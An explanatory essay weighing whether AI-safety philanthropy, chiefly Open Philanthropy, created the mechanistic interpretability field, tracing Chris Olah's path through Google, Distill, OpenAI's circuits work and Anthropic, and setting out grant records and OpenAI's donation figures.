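# Did safety philanthropy create the interpretability field that companies later funded?

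## What does the seeding argument claim, and how could it be tested?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to reverse engineer neural networks by working out, from the numbers inside a trained model, how it turns an input into an output. Researchers have to work this out because engineers don't write the steps themselves. They choose a training procedure and supply examples, and training produces the model's millions or billions of numbers, called weights. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for calling an analysis mechanistic. The analysis must examine the model's internal parts, not just its inputs and outputs, and it must establish cause and effect by interfering with those parts, for example by switching one off and seeing what changes.

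A small example is the induction head. When a text has the form "A B A", a language model will often continue it with "B". After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", for instance, it tends to continue with "sat on the mat". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, explained how in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. A language model contains many attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to later ones, and these sit in layers. Two heads in different layers work together to continue the pattern. The head in the earlier layer copies into each position the identity of the word just before it, so the position holding "B" also records that "A" came before. The head in the later layer, working at the final "A", matches that "A" against the copied information, finds the position holding "B", and raises the probability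 of "B" as the next word. A single layer cannot do this. As *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, "B" and the second "A" start with no information in common, so the earlier layer has to supply it.

Researchers can test this explanation. The rule works for any A and B, including random sequences, so a memorised table of common phrases cannot account for it. When Olsson and colleagues switched off induction heads in small models, those models got much worse at using earlier text to predict later text. For large models they had mostly correlations, and they called their case circumstantial. The example also covers only a small part of what a model does. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) note in *Mechanistic?* that, on the strictest definition of the field, researchers would also have to explain how the model recognises the text as a repeating pattern.

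Some researchers study interpretability out of curiosity, and many do it for safety. Olsson and colleagues hoped that understanding the structures behind a model's outputs would help people fix today's problems and anticipate those of more powerful models. But Barez and colleagues write that much of the field assumes understanding makes systems safer, and that this assumption is "largely untested". It is therefore reasonable to ask how companies and investors came to fund a young science whose main promised benefit nobody has firmly established.

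### Who pays

The companies and other organisations that train leading AI models employ interpretability researchers directly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly argued for the subject in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*.

Safety philanthropy is the work of donors and grantmakers whose stated aim is to reduce large-scale risks from advanced AI. The largest grantmaker is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its main funding partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy's *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group Interpretability Work* describes a two-year grant of $737,000 to a group led by the researcher Atticus Geiger for research, open course materials and a mentorship programme.

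The best-known venture investment in interpretability is Goodfire, a startup that the Longterm Wiki lists at a valuation of $1.25 billion in February 2026.

Safety-motivated investments fall between these groups. A person who wants to reduce AI risk may buy shares in an AI company, as several of Anthropic's first backers did. The motive is philanthropic, but the investor receives a shareholder's claim, so the money is not a grant. Adding these investments to the grants would make the figure for philanthropy's contribution much larger.

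According to the seeding argument, safety philanthropy made mechanistic interpretability credible enough for companies and investors to fund it. Supporters of the argument are referring to grants, fellowships, and the online forums where people worried about AI risk discussed the work.

### Who makes the claim, and in what words

The blogger Scott Alexander made a broad version of the seeding argument in *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* (2023). Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and many of them rank AI risk among the most important problems. Alexander was defending the movement at a low point, after the fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a failed attempt by OpenAI's board to remove its chief executive. His post mostly lists the movement's achievements, and those in AI include "the foundations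 of AI interpretability".

Alexander lists an achievement under effective altruism (EA) "if EA either provided the funding or did the work", and admits to "slightly conflating EA, rationalism, and AI doomerism". The latter two are communities that overlap with EA. The only evidence for the interpretability entry is a footnote, which doesn't mention a grant or an amount of money. In the footnote, Alexander recognises four members of Anthropic's interpretability team as effective altruists, including its leader, Chris Olah, and says Anthropic's safety staff seem to lean that way overall.

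The post's interpretability entry is a claim about who the researchers were, while other footnotes are about money and shares of responsibility. For malaria nets, Alexander compares the charity's yearly revenue (about $100 million) with what the movement's charity evaluator directs to it (about $90 million) and concludes that the movement pays for most of the work. For cage-free hens, Alexander gives the movement half the credit, since only some of the organisations behind the campaigns belonged to the movement.

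Alexander's rule would credit effective altruism with a company researcher's interpretability work if the researcher had ties to the movement, even if no philanthropist had funded it. Those ties may have shaped the researcher's choice of problem or brought them together with colleagues. Showing this would take evidence about the researcher's beliefs and what they would have done without them, and a list of grants would be no help. The ties also don't show whether philanthropic money made the work possible. The distinction matters to donors who want to create another such field. They should make more grants if money created this one. If the people did, donors might do better to persuade talented researchers to care about the problem, or might find that such people take company jobs without any help.

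Alexander's rule also lets both sides count the same work. Someone who thinks the movement laid the foundations can cite four effective altruists on a company team, and someone who thinks the labs led the field can cite the same four people and their employer, even though both agree on who worked where.

*The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), by Dylan Matthews, who works at Coefficient Giving, similarly credits Olah's judgement rather than anyone's grant. Matthews recalls meeting Olah, who was then working at Google, at an effective altruism conference in 2015, and writes that Olah "more or less founded the field of mechanistic interpretability". The essay argues that people who took AI risk seriously early on made a heavy personal bet and were right.

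Coefficient Giving, the main funder, claims less for itself than Alexander claims for the movement. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger writes that from 2015 the organisation "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" by supporting people who went on to do defining work in "alignment, control, and governance". Alignment here means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, and control means limiting the harm if they do not. Berger doesn't mention interpretability in the letter or in his article in Stanford Social Innovation Review. The article does contain the funder's clearest statement about companies, which is that, thanks in part to early grants, AI safety is "better placed than it would have been otherwise" to meet what companies and policymakers now want from it.

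Berger's example in both places is MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers. Open Philanthropy first funded the programme's forerunner in 2019, with a grant of $250,000, when it was a student side project. The first MATS cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 fellows each, and reports that more than 80 per cent of its alumni work in AI safety and security.

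When the funder mentions interpretability, it is usually in passing. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen list it among techniques for catching bad behaviour in models, and say they have funded some of the research on that list. A companion piece from October 2025, *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, mentions it as one of the subjects in which MATS finds mentors for its fellows. Open Philanthropy comes closest to claiming influence in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, which credits graduates of MATS and three other programmes with contributions to "key safety areas like interpretability".

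The October 2025 piece is a pitch to other donors, and its section on philanthropic wins ranges from hacking benchmarks to online courses. A funder that believed it had paid for the founding of interpretability would have had every reason to include that. Still, a short list leaves things out, and the Geiger grant shows that the organisation did spend money on the subject. The omission is modest evidence that the funder doesn't believe it paid for the field's founding, and weaker evidence that it didn't. The boldest claim comes from the movement's defenders, while the grantmaker's own claims are mostly about training people.

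Saphra and Wiegreffe write from the viewpoint of NLP interpretability, the older academic study of what goes on inside language models, centred on computational linguistics conferences. They complain that the mechanistic interpretability community, many of whose members came to the subject through worries about AI risk, often reinvented the older community's methods and rediscovered its findings. They still credit the newcomers with the field's "newfound popularity", and they note that effective altruist charities have given out millions in research grants. This credit carries more weight because it comes from critics. But the popularity they describe is among students and academics who want advisors, grants and an audience. They do not say that it led any company to fund interpretability.

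### Four things the argument could mean

The claim that philanthropy seeded the field can mean any of four things, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

The origin claim is that safety philanthropy paid for the salaries, the computing, or the free time of the people who did the founding work. Whether that is true depends partly on how one defines the field. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses of the name "mechanistic interpretability": research that finds the causal mechanisms inside a network, any study of a model's internals, the work of a particular community, and all interpretability research. If the field includes any study of a model's internals, the claim is very unlikely to be true, since Barez and colleagues trace studies of what networks represent internally back to the 1980s. If the field is the community's work, the claim is nearly true by definition,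 at least if one counts people as well as money, because Saphra and Wiegreffe place authors in that community partly by whether they came in through AI safety circles. The claim is most fairly tested on the reverse-engineering programme that took the name in 2020, when Olah and colleagues at OpenAI began to publish their work on circuits.

The growth claim is that philanthropy made the field larger than it would otherwise have been, with more researchers, groups and papers. This could be true even if somebody else founded the field.

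The seeding argument's central claim is that philanthropy made interpretability credible, persuading companies and investors that it deserved their money. This is harder to establish than growth because it concerns people's reasons: some executive or investor must have decided differently because of a result, person or organisation that grants had helped to produce. Credibility can also change independently of growth, since a field can double in size without impressing anyone who controls a budget, and one striking result from a company's own staff can impress them even if the field hasn't grown.

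The necessity claim could mean that, without the philanthropy, companies would have invested later, invested less, or never invested. A one-year delay is plausible but hard to measure, while "never" would require that no company would have paid anyone to study a model it did not understand. In the replies to Matthews's essay, one defender of effective altruism's record on AI concedes that some of its wins would have come anyway but argues that "happening earlier is still better", which defends the mildest version of the claim, that investment would have come later.

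None of the first three claims implies that philanthropy was necessary. A donor could have paid for the founding papers, doubled the size of the field and won over a chief executive, even if a company would have done the same work unprompted a few months later.

### The lab-led account

The rival view is that researchers at AI labs started the field and led it throughout, and that philanthropy followed them into a subject that already interested companies. The circuits work came from OpenAI and the induction head papers from Anthropic. Companies had the trained models, computing power and engineers, as well as their own motives. A commenter named Henry, replying to Matthews, says AI companies would probably have done interpretability regardless of the safety movement, "because customers don't want a black box".

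*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reaches a similar view from publication counts. It finds that mechanistic interpretability reached 100 papers across three venues in 2025, a 3.7-fold increase, and attributes the demand to the boom in language models, arguing that larger and more consequential models create stronger pressure to understand them. The count is good evidence that the field grew fast, but the explanation is an interpretation, since the same growth would appear if grants had trained the researchers. Growth in 2025 also provides little evidence about who funded the field in 2020.

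Anyone who holds the lab-led account has to reject the origin claim. They will also reject the credibility claim, arguing that companies needed no persuading about a subject their own employees had started, and all but the mildest form of the necessity claim. They can accept the growth claim. Grants may well have added students, courses and university groups to a field the labs already led, and the labs may even have hired some of those students.

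This account also has a weakness, since a company can employ a researcher without wanting the research for business reasons. Managers sometimes let a valued employee pursue a private conviction, and if that conviction came from the AI safety community, the movement had an influence that would not appear in grant records. The commercial motive is also disputed. Contrary to Henry, Berger and Oehlsen argue that firms have "comparatively weak commercial incentives" to invest in AI safety and security, and that philanthropists should step in for this reason. Both arguments rest on what companies ought to want, and neither includes data on what companies did. The two arguments may also be compatible. Interpretability could be one of the few safety topics that a company would pay for anyway, because understanding a model also helps the firm debug it.

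### Four tests

| Version | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Grants covered the salaries or computing behind the first papers | A company employed the authors and paid for the computing |
| Growth | People and groups with grants make up a large share of those who entered the field | Entry rose just as fast where no grants went |
| Credibility | An executive or investor acted on something that grants had produced | Company teams came before the grants, or decision-makers relied on their own staff and customers |
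| Necessity | Similar companies or topics without safety money attracted little investment | They attracted as much, at about the same time |

The simplest test is whether grants for interpretability, or for people who went into it, came before companies and investors decided to fund the field. Open Philanthropy has funded AI safety since 2015, well before the circuits work, but by Berger and Oehlsen's account the early money went to academic research, policy institutions and training across the whole subject, so 2015 should not be treated as the year interpretability was first funded. Much of the organisation's technical safety money is also recent. Coefficient Giving reports $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025 for all technical topics together. Even if the relevant grants did come first, that would show only that they could have influenced the later decisions.

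Payrolls, grant records and the affiliations printed on papers can show who paid for the research. Checking them is the most direct test of origin, and often the easiest. The induction heads paper lists one affiliation, Anthropic, and rests on an analysis of 34 models and more than 50,000 trials in which researchers switched off a head, so someone had to pay for the computing. The affiliation does not settle where Anthropic's own money came from. If safety donors put up a lab's early capital, the same salary can be described as corporate spending or as a result of the donors' concern about safety. Such funding is best classed as safety-motivated investment and counted separately.

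The third test is to trace a path from a grant to a company's decision, naming the person or organisation involved at each step. A grant might pay for a fellowship, a fellow produce a result, and a lab hire the fellow or start a team because of it. A partial example comes from a neighbouring subject. Coefficient Giving funded Theorem, a research nonprofit working on mathematical proofs that AI-written code is correct, and Theorem later became a startup backed by Y Combinator, a well-known investor in young companies. But nothing in Coefficient Giving's description shows that Y Combinator invested because of the work the grant paid for. The link between the grant and the decision will usually be the hardest to establish, because it takes an investor's memo, a founder's recollection or a hiring record, and people looking back on a success tend to give too much credit to what helped.

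Nobody can rerun the 2010s without the donors, so the only real way to test whether they were necessary is to compare cases, such as different companies. In the discussion under Matthews's essay, a commenter ranked labs by recent citations to their interpretability papers and expected Anthropic and Google DeepMind to come out ahead of OpenAI, with everyone else far behind, on almost any definition of interpretability. All these companies have customers who would rather not buy a black box, so customer demand alone does not explain the gap. But the labs also differ in wealth, research culture and their founders' convictions. If the gap follows the founders' convictions, that would be evidence that the movement's people mattered more than its grants. The search was also quick, and the commenter warned that it may miscount Anthropic, which does not publish its papers in the usual places.

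One could also compare fields. NLP interpretability held its first dedicated workshop in 2018 and had its own track at the main computational linguistics conference by 2020. Safety donors play no part in Saphra and Wiegreffe's history of that rise, so the study of language models' internals could gain academic standing without them. A more telling test of the seeding argument would be to measure how much companies were spending on that older research before the newer community arrived.

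## Who did the founding work, and who paid for it?

University researchers were looking inside neural networks well before the circuits work. In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, at New York University, traced the activity of units inside a photo-classifying network back to the pixels that caused it. Units in the early layers responded to edges and patches of colour, and units in later layers responded to things like dogs' faces. The resulting images also showed faults in the network's design, and fixing them made the network more accurate. This was an early sign that engineers with no interest in AI risk might still want this kind of research.

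In 2017 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that included David Bau and Bolei Zhou published *Network Dissection*, which used a score instead of a researcher's visual judgment to identify what each unit in a neural network detected. The group gathered images on which people had marked where concepts such as "lamp" or "grass" appeared. For each unit, they compared the region where it fired strongly with the region people had marked for a concept, and divided the area of overlap by the total area the two regions covered. A unit that scored high enough for "lamp" counted as a lamp detector.

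Language researchers started publishing similar studies in 2016. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the methods of this NLP interpretability work. One of the most common was the probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's internal activity. Probes soon drew criticism because badly designed ones seemed to find more information in random representations than in trained ones. Many NLP interpretability researchers struggled to find an audience until the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018. The workshop quickly became one of the most popular at any computational linguistics conference.

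The people who began the study of model internals were largely academics, so neither the labs nor safety donors can claim to have started it. The origin claim therefore depends on the circuits work of Chris Olah's team, which grew out of research on images. Language research had little standing in machine learning at the time. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite a count showing that, at a leading machine learning conference in 2020, more than three times as many papers referenced the main computer vision conference as referenced any computational linguistics conference.

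### From the Thiel Fellowship to Google

Olah left university in Canada to support an acquaintance whom the police had wrongly accused of making bombs. In 2012 he won a $100,000 Thiel Fellowship, which pays people under 20 to spend two years on their own projects. In *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, an interview by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within effective altruism, Olah said the approval was worth more to him than the money. He said the adults in his life had opposed his choices but "totally came around" once somebody had backed him with $100,000.

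Olah spent about the first year on 3D printers. Then Michael Nielsen, who was writing a textbook on neural networks, ran a seminar series in Toronto to try out the material, and Olah got hooked. Nielsen then treated him much like a graduate student for six months or a year.

The fellowship fits part of the origin claim, since it paid for the free time in which Olah moved into the field. But its purpose was to let gifted young people skip university, and Olah was working on 3D printers when he applied, so it was not safety philanthropy. At most, his case shows that a donor can help start a field by funding a promising person with no conditions attached, which is different from what the seeding argument claims.

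In 2012 or 2013, Olah had dinner with Holden Karnofsky, who had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and would later fund AI safety work as head of Open Philanthropy. Dario Amodei, then a graduate student who was giving GiveWell a good deal of his stipend, had introduced them. Olah pitched his 3D-printing project, and Karnofsky said it didn't seem valuable except as a way to build skills. On Olah's account, the dinner led to neither a grant nor a research topic, and when 80,000 Hours asked whether Karnofsky had steered him towards machine learning, he said "not at all".

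Olah then toured research groups giving talks. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepted him as a doctoral student, but he didn't take the place. Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers, offered him an internship at Google Brain, a research group of about 30 people. Olah was an intern there for two years before he became a full employee. He worked on several projects, but says he mostly tried to find out what was going on inside neural networks. Very few other people were doing this. He mentions Zeiler, who had more or less stopped, and Alex Mordvintsev, a Google colleague.

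Google paid for this research years before anyone called it mechanistic interpretability, which is good evidence for the lab-led account. It is weaker evidence that Google wanted interpretability research in particular, since the company may have been letting a talented intern pursue their own interests.

Olah already cared about AI risk while Google was paying him. He co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 list of research problems, and tried a few times to talk with colleagues about effective altruism, though he thinks they "were just confused by me". Their confusion suggests that the interest was his own and that Google hadn't hired him for it. He was also motivated by curiosity. He says he was gripped at 19 by the fact that engineers had systems doing things no human could program directly, and nobody knew how they worked.

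### What the pictures showed

In 2015 Mordvintsev found a way to run an image network partly in reverse, and Olah dropped his other projects to join him. They called the result DeepDream. It keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the image's pixels until the neurons in some layer fire strongly. The hallucinatory pictures spread across the internet, but Olah says the attention didn't do much for the research. Much of that interest came from psychologists who wanted to know whether the images explained drug experiences.

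The group then refined the method into feature visualisation, which it presented in *Feature Visualization* (2017). The researchers choose a neuron and start with an image of random noise. They calculate how a small change in each pixel would affect how strongly the neuron fires, shift all the pixels slightly in the direction that makes it fire more strongly, and repeat. This produces an image close to the one that makes the neuron fire most strongly.

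The alternative, showing the network thousands of photographs and noting which ones excite the neuron, has trouble separating things that often appear together. If a neuron fires for pictures of dogs on lawns, it might be detecting the dog or the grass. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah explains that the optimised image separates correlation from causation, because it contains only what made the neuron fire. When his team optimised images for the network's "barbell" category, the images included arms, because the network had learned to treat the arm as part of the barbell.

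Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017) applied the method to every layer of an image network called GoogLeNet. It describes the network as detecting edges first, then using edges to detect textures, textures to detect patterns, and patterns to detect parts of objects.

The method had two weaknesses. Later researchers, including Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), questioned how reliably the pictures show what a network does. And a picture of what activates a neuron reveals little about what the network uses the neuron for. A few months after its earlier work, the Google team acknowledged in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* that the work had not explained how neurons connect to what the network does in practice.

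### Distill and its prize

Olah and his colleagues published much of this in Distill, an online journal that he founded with Shan Carter, also of Google Brain. It ran from 2016 to 2021, with a formal launch in March 2017. Researchers who wrote exceptionally clear explanations or built interactive diagrams usually put them on blogs, which counted for little in university hiring and promotion. The editors described the journal as an adapter that would put such work through peer review, list it in Google Scholar and give it the standing of an academic publication.

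Interpretability was only one of Distill's subjects, and some of its best-known articles explain optimisation methods. But the founders connected the journal with safety. *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid* explains that one of the reasons for the journal is that people should be able to "understand and safely control" how machine learning techniques work.

It is hard to say who paid for the journal *Distill*. Carter and Olah (2017) called it an independent organisation in their launch announcement, working with OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research, the research arm of the startup investor Y Combinator. Kent Anderson, a publishing executive, doubted that it was independent. In The Scholarly Kitchen's *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher* (2018), he reported that Google owned the web domain and that he could find no sign of a separate legal entity. He also counted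 26 authors, 21 of whom worked for Google, though he seems to have counted bylines, because Olah alone makes up six of the 26. Anderson wrote to the editors and got no answer, so his view that *Distill* was in effect a Google house journal remains a plausible inference.

The journal's main input was its editors' time, which nobody paid for directly. The editors were volunteers with research jobs, and Distill (2018) estimated that some articles took 20 to 80 hours of their mentoring. Their employers, mainly Google in the early years, therefore supported the journal indirectly by paying the salaries that let them volunteer.

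The Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning is much better documented. It began with a $125,000 endowment for awards of about $10,000 each, and Distill describes it as legally separate from the journal. Open Philanthropy contributed $25,000, a fifth of the total, and agreed to administer the prize. The other $100,000 came from DeepMind, Olah, Jeff Dean, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI.

Open Philanthropy, a safety donor, paid for something close to interpretability when it funded the Distill Prize, three years before the circuits work. Its stated reasons make the grant much weaker evidence for the seeding argument than the timing suggests. In *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning*, it writes that it wanted to encourage a culture of understanding how machine learning systems work, and to meet researchers who could write clearly and might be open to thinking about AI risk. Better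 interpretability was a possible further benefit, but "not a major consideration".

Open Philanthropy also estimated what would happen without its money. It gave a 60 per cent chance that someone would run the prize just as well, 30 per cent that someone would run it less well, and 10 per cent that there would be no prize. It therefore thought its contribution would probably make no difference, even to the prize's quality. Grantmakers seldom publish such estimates, and these are more believable because they are modest. The prize started poorly. By August 2018 the editors had received 59 submissions, some of them entire lecture series, and had not yet chosen a winner.

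It is unclear how much the journal itself made interpretability more respectable. By August 2018 it had published 12 papers, attracted more than a million readers, and averaged 23 citations a paper. But when the editors suspended it in July 2021, they wrote in Distill (2021) that they no longer believed the theory behind it, because open-minded institutions would take good work seriously wherever it appeared and conservative ones remained unmoved by an unusual journal. Olah told 80,000 Hours that the journal's status made a real difference only to a small group of institutions in between, though he still thought Distill had been useful as an example of what interpretability research could look like. The editors were tired when they made this judgement and were thinking about universities, so it doesn't show whether the articles impressed anyone in charge of a company's budget.

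### The circuits work at OpenAI

After a few years at Google, Olah had a clearer idea of how he wanted to do interpretability, one he calls "very idiosyncratic". He wanted to build a research group around it and share results publicly as they came in. He discussed this with his manager and Dean. Both were supportive, but all three agreed that Google probably wasn't the best place for it, so he went to OpenAI and founded the Clarity team.

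The move complicates the lab-led account. One leading company had employed the field's central figure for about five years, but let him take the idea elsewhere when he wanted to turn his private interest into a programme. OpenAI, which had taken donations from people and organisations worried about AI risk, then gave him a team.

The team's first article on circuits, *Zoom In*, appeared in Distill on 10 March 2020, with OpenAI as the authors' affiliation. Its main idea is that the connections in a network can be interpreted if one knows what they connect. A weight between two neurons is just a number on its own, but it becomes meaningful once feature visualisation has shown that one neuron detects wheels and the other detects cars.

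Olah often uses the car detector to explain this. In an image network, the connection from one neuron to another is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. The later neuron multiplies the earlier neurons' activity by these weights and adds up the results, so where a weight is positive, finding the earlier feature makes the later neuron fire more. The car detector has positive weights for windows at the top and wheels at the bottom, and it also takes input from a detector for car bodies. It fires most when all of these are in the right places. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that join them, and this one is a short program for recognising cars.

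People are good at finding stories in pictures, and the story about windows and wheels could be just another one. The team's best answer to this objection was its research on curve detectors, neurons that respond to a curve at a particular angle. Curve detectors in an earlier layer excite later ones that respond to the same orientation and inhibit those that respond to the opposite one. As the preferred angle rotates from one neuron to the next, the pattern of weights rotates with it. The researchers used this explanation to write the weights by hand. According to Olah (2023) in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, they rebuilt the entire circuit from scratch, and a hand-written part of this kind can replace the original part in the network and do the same job.

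This was a harder test than most explanations in machine learning face, because a wrong account of the curve detectors would have produced weights that didn't work. Feature visualisations are much weaker evidence, and Olah treats them mostly as suggestive names for neurons, like the names of variables in a program. Another attraction of the programme was that the team found the same features, and even the same circuits, in networks with different designs and training data, which gave other researchers reason to think the findings were general. OpenAI also published visualisations of the neurons on a website called Microscope, so that outsiders could examine the same neurons as the team.

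Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who had explained Olah's views to an online safety forum the year before, was impressed largely for this reason. In his post on *Zoom In*, he praised its "specific, concrete, testable claims" and thought researchers might be able to build a field on them. So the people most worried about AI risk were an eager audience for the work. But Hubinger was responding to results that a lab had already paid for, as the lab-led account predicts.

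The results also had clear limits. In 2021 Olah put the largest circuit his team had carefully understood at about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and the method of naming each neuron and reading its connections fails for those. Olah also recalls a longtime colleague telling him matter-of-factly that all interpretability research was "bullshit".

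### Why Olah gave it a new name

Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the term "mechanistic interpretability" to Olah, who first used it publicly in the series of articles that began with *Zoom In*. He has since said that he wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods. These were the usual form of interpretability for image networks, and they highlight the pixels that most affected a network's answer. A saliency map of a photograph labelled "car" might highlight the wheels, but it doesn't show how the network used them. By 2020, several papers had also questioned whether the maps were reliable.

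The word "mechanistic" referred to the aim of explaining the steps between a network's input and its output. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares this to the task of a programmer who has only the compiled version of a program, a long string of machine instructions, and must recover something like the source code. The network's weights correspond to the compiled program.

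The field's name came from a dispute over methods among people who studied image networks, rather than from the debate about AI risk, as one might expect if safety philanthropy had launched the field. This is only slight evidence for the lab-led account, because a researcher who wants money for safety reasons may still choose a name that appeals to other scientists. Olah and several colleagues left OpenAI in December 2020 to help start Anthropic, where they turned from images to language models and kept using the term. Their new work overlapped with older NLP research, whose practitioners later complained that the newcomers ignored them.

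### Testing the origin claim

| Period | Work | Who employed or supported the people | Safety philanthropy's direct part |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2013 | Academic studies of image and language models | Mainly universities | None in Saphra and Wiegreffe's history of the language research |
| 2012 to about 2014 | Olah moves into neural networks | Thiel Fellowship | None; the fellowship had other aims |
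| About 2014 to 2018 | DeepDream and feature visualisation | Google | None known |
| 2016 to 2021 | Distill | Volunteer editors, at first mostly on Google salaries | $25,000 towards a separate prize |
| 2020 to 2021 | Circuits work | OpenAI | None known to the team itself |

The evidence is heavily against the claim that safety donors paid the field's founders directly. Google and OpenAI paid the salaries of the researchers who produced the important results. The clearest payment from a safety donor is $25,000 for a prize that rewarded clear writing about any part of machine learning. The donor thought somebody else would probably have run the prize otherwise.

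Supporters of the seeding argument can still credit the safety movement for motivating Olah. He told 80,000 Hours that he studied networks partly because he worried about deploying powerful systems that give the right answers for the wrong reasons.

But another part of the interview suggests that the motive was not decisive. Olah compares research to a market in which a scientist can do well by backing ideas that others undervalue. He says a scientist can do that by caring about something most people don't, such as safety, or by having an insight that few people share. He puts much of his own work in the second category. He bet that anyone who tried hard enough could really understand a neural network, which most researchers didn't believe. Curiosity had drawn him to the question at 19, and might have kept him there without any worry about AI risk. But he was looking back after the bet had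 begun to succeed, and people aren't always good judges of their own motives.

The labs' money may not have been essential either. Olah had an offer to do a doctorate with Bengio, so he could have studied the same question at a university, though perhaps more slowly and with less computing power. He would have been unlikely to get his own team there in his twenties, as he did at OpenAI. Whether safety donors deserve some credit for that team depends on how much of OpenAI's money came from them.

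## Did the labs' own money come from safety donors?

OpenAI was a nonprofit funded by donations when Olah joined it from Google, so donations funded his first salary there. One of the largest donors was Open Philanthropy, which in March 2017 recommended a grant of $10 million a year for three years. The money came from Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation. The foundation's record of the grant, *OpenAI — General Support*, lists it as general support, so OpenAI could spend it as it chose.

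Anthropic, where Olah and several colleagues went next, raised its money by selling shares, and Moskovitz was one of the first buyers. His fortune therefore helped fund two of Olah's employers in a row, first through a gift and then through an investment.

### What the OpenAI grant was for

OpenAI had approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy (2017) responded by proposing general support and a seat on OpenAI's board for its own executive director, Holden Karnofsky. He and one other board member would oversee the lab's safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research.

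Open Philanthropy did not list interpretability among its reasons. It could not have had Olah's team in mind, because Olah was still at Google. It also said that it found it very hard to plan more than ten years ahead, and that it would rather be close to an important lab than support "any particular line of research". It is hard to see this as a decision to fund the circuits work.

One of Open Philanthropy's reasons does resemble the seeding argument. It thought that labs like OpenAI and DeepMind would be essential for raising the "profile and legitimacy" of work on AI risk, and that closer involvement with one of them would improve the career options of researchers who wanted to work on safety. Open Philanthropy was describing the mechanism behind the credibility claim three years before *Zoom In*, though for safety as a whole, not interpretability specifically. The page was written at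 the start of the partnership, when Open Philanthropy could only hope for these effects, so it is not evidence that they occurred. Open Philanthropy planned to assess later whether the partnership had made concrete differences to what OpenAI did.

Some critics doubted that the grant would pay for safety research at all. A commenter on the 2017 blog post *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* wrote that they would be pleasantly surprised to learn the money had gone to a good safety programme, but that the published explanation for the grant would then have been badly misleading.

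According to disclosures on the grant page, two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis went on to lead Anthropic, and Karnofsky now works there. In both the seeding argument and the lab-led account, donors and lab researchers are separate groups, one of which influenced the other. These personal ties make it hard to say which group a given idea came from. They are also a reason to be careful with Open Philanthropy's favourable judgement of OpenAI's leaders.

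### How much of OpenAI's money it was

OpenAI's nonprofit tax filings, collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, list contributions of $13.8 million in 2016, $33.2 million in 2017, $49.9 million in 2018 and $33.6 million in 2019, for a total of $130.5 million. Open Philanthropy's $30 million is 23 per cent of that. If we count only up to the end of 2018, because Microsoft invested $1 billion in mid-2019, Open Philanthropy's share is two payments of $10 million, or 21 per cent of $96.9 million. OpenAI (2024) gives figures consistent with these totals, with less than $45 million donated by Elon Musk and more than $90 million by everyone else.

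The percentage may understate what the grant, a promised $10 million a year, was worth to OpenAI, because the lab was having trouble raising money at the time. In late 2017, during a dispute over who would control a planned for-profit company, Musk withheld funding, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries and operations. The lab then aimed to raise $100 million in 2018 and got just under half, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, a running account of their 2026 trial. But Open Philanthropy was usually reluctant to supply too much of any organisation's budget, and it made the grant partly because OpenAI had other significant sources of money.

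Musk was the largest donor. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that he testified to giving roughly $38 million in quarterly donations and office rent. If Musk counts as a safety donor, he and Open Philanthropy together supplied about half of the money. One reason to count him is that he had warned for years that AI could endanger humanity. But by OpenAI's account he also wanted majority ownership and a serious competitor to Google, and safety philanthropy should probably be defined more narrowly. The trial report's list of major donors in 2018 is similarly mixed, including Good Ventures, Amazon's cloud computing business, and Alameda Research, the trading firm of Sam Bankman-Fried, who also ran FTX.

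The filings also show that the nonprofit paid Olah $286,073 in 2019, more than anyone else whose salary it reported, and that related organisations paid him another $133,485. So about two thirds of his pay in the year before *Zoom In* came from the donor-funded nonprofit. If Open Philanthropy is credited with 23 per cent of the nonprofit's spending, its share of the $286,073 was about $66,000.

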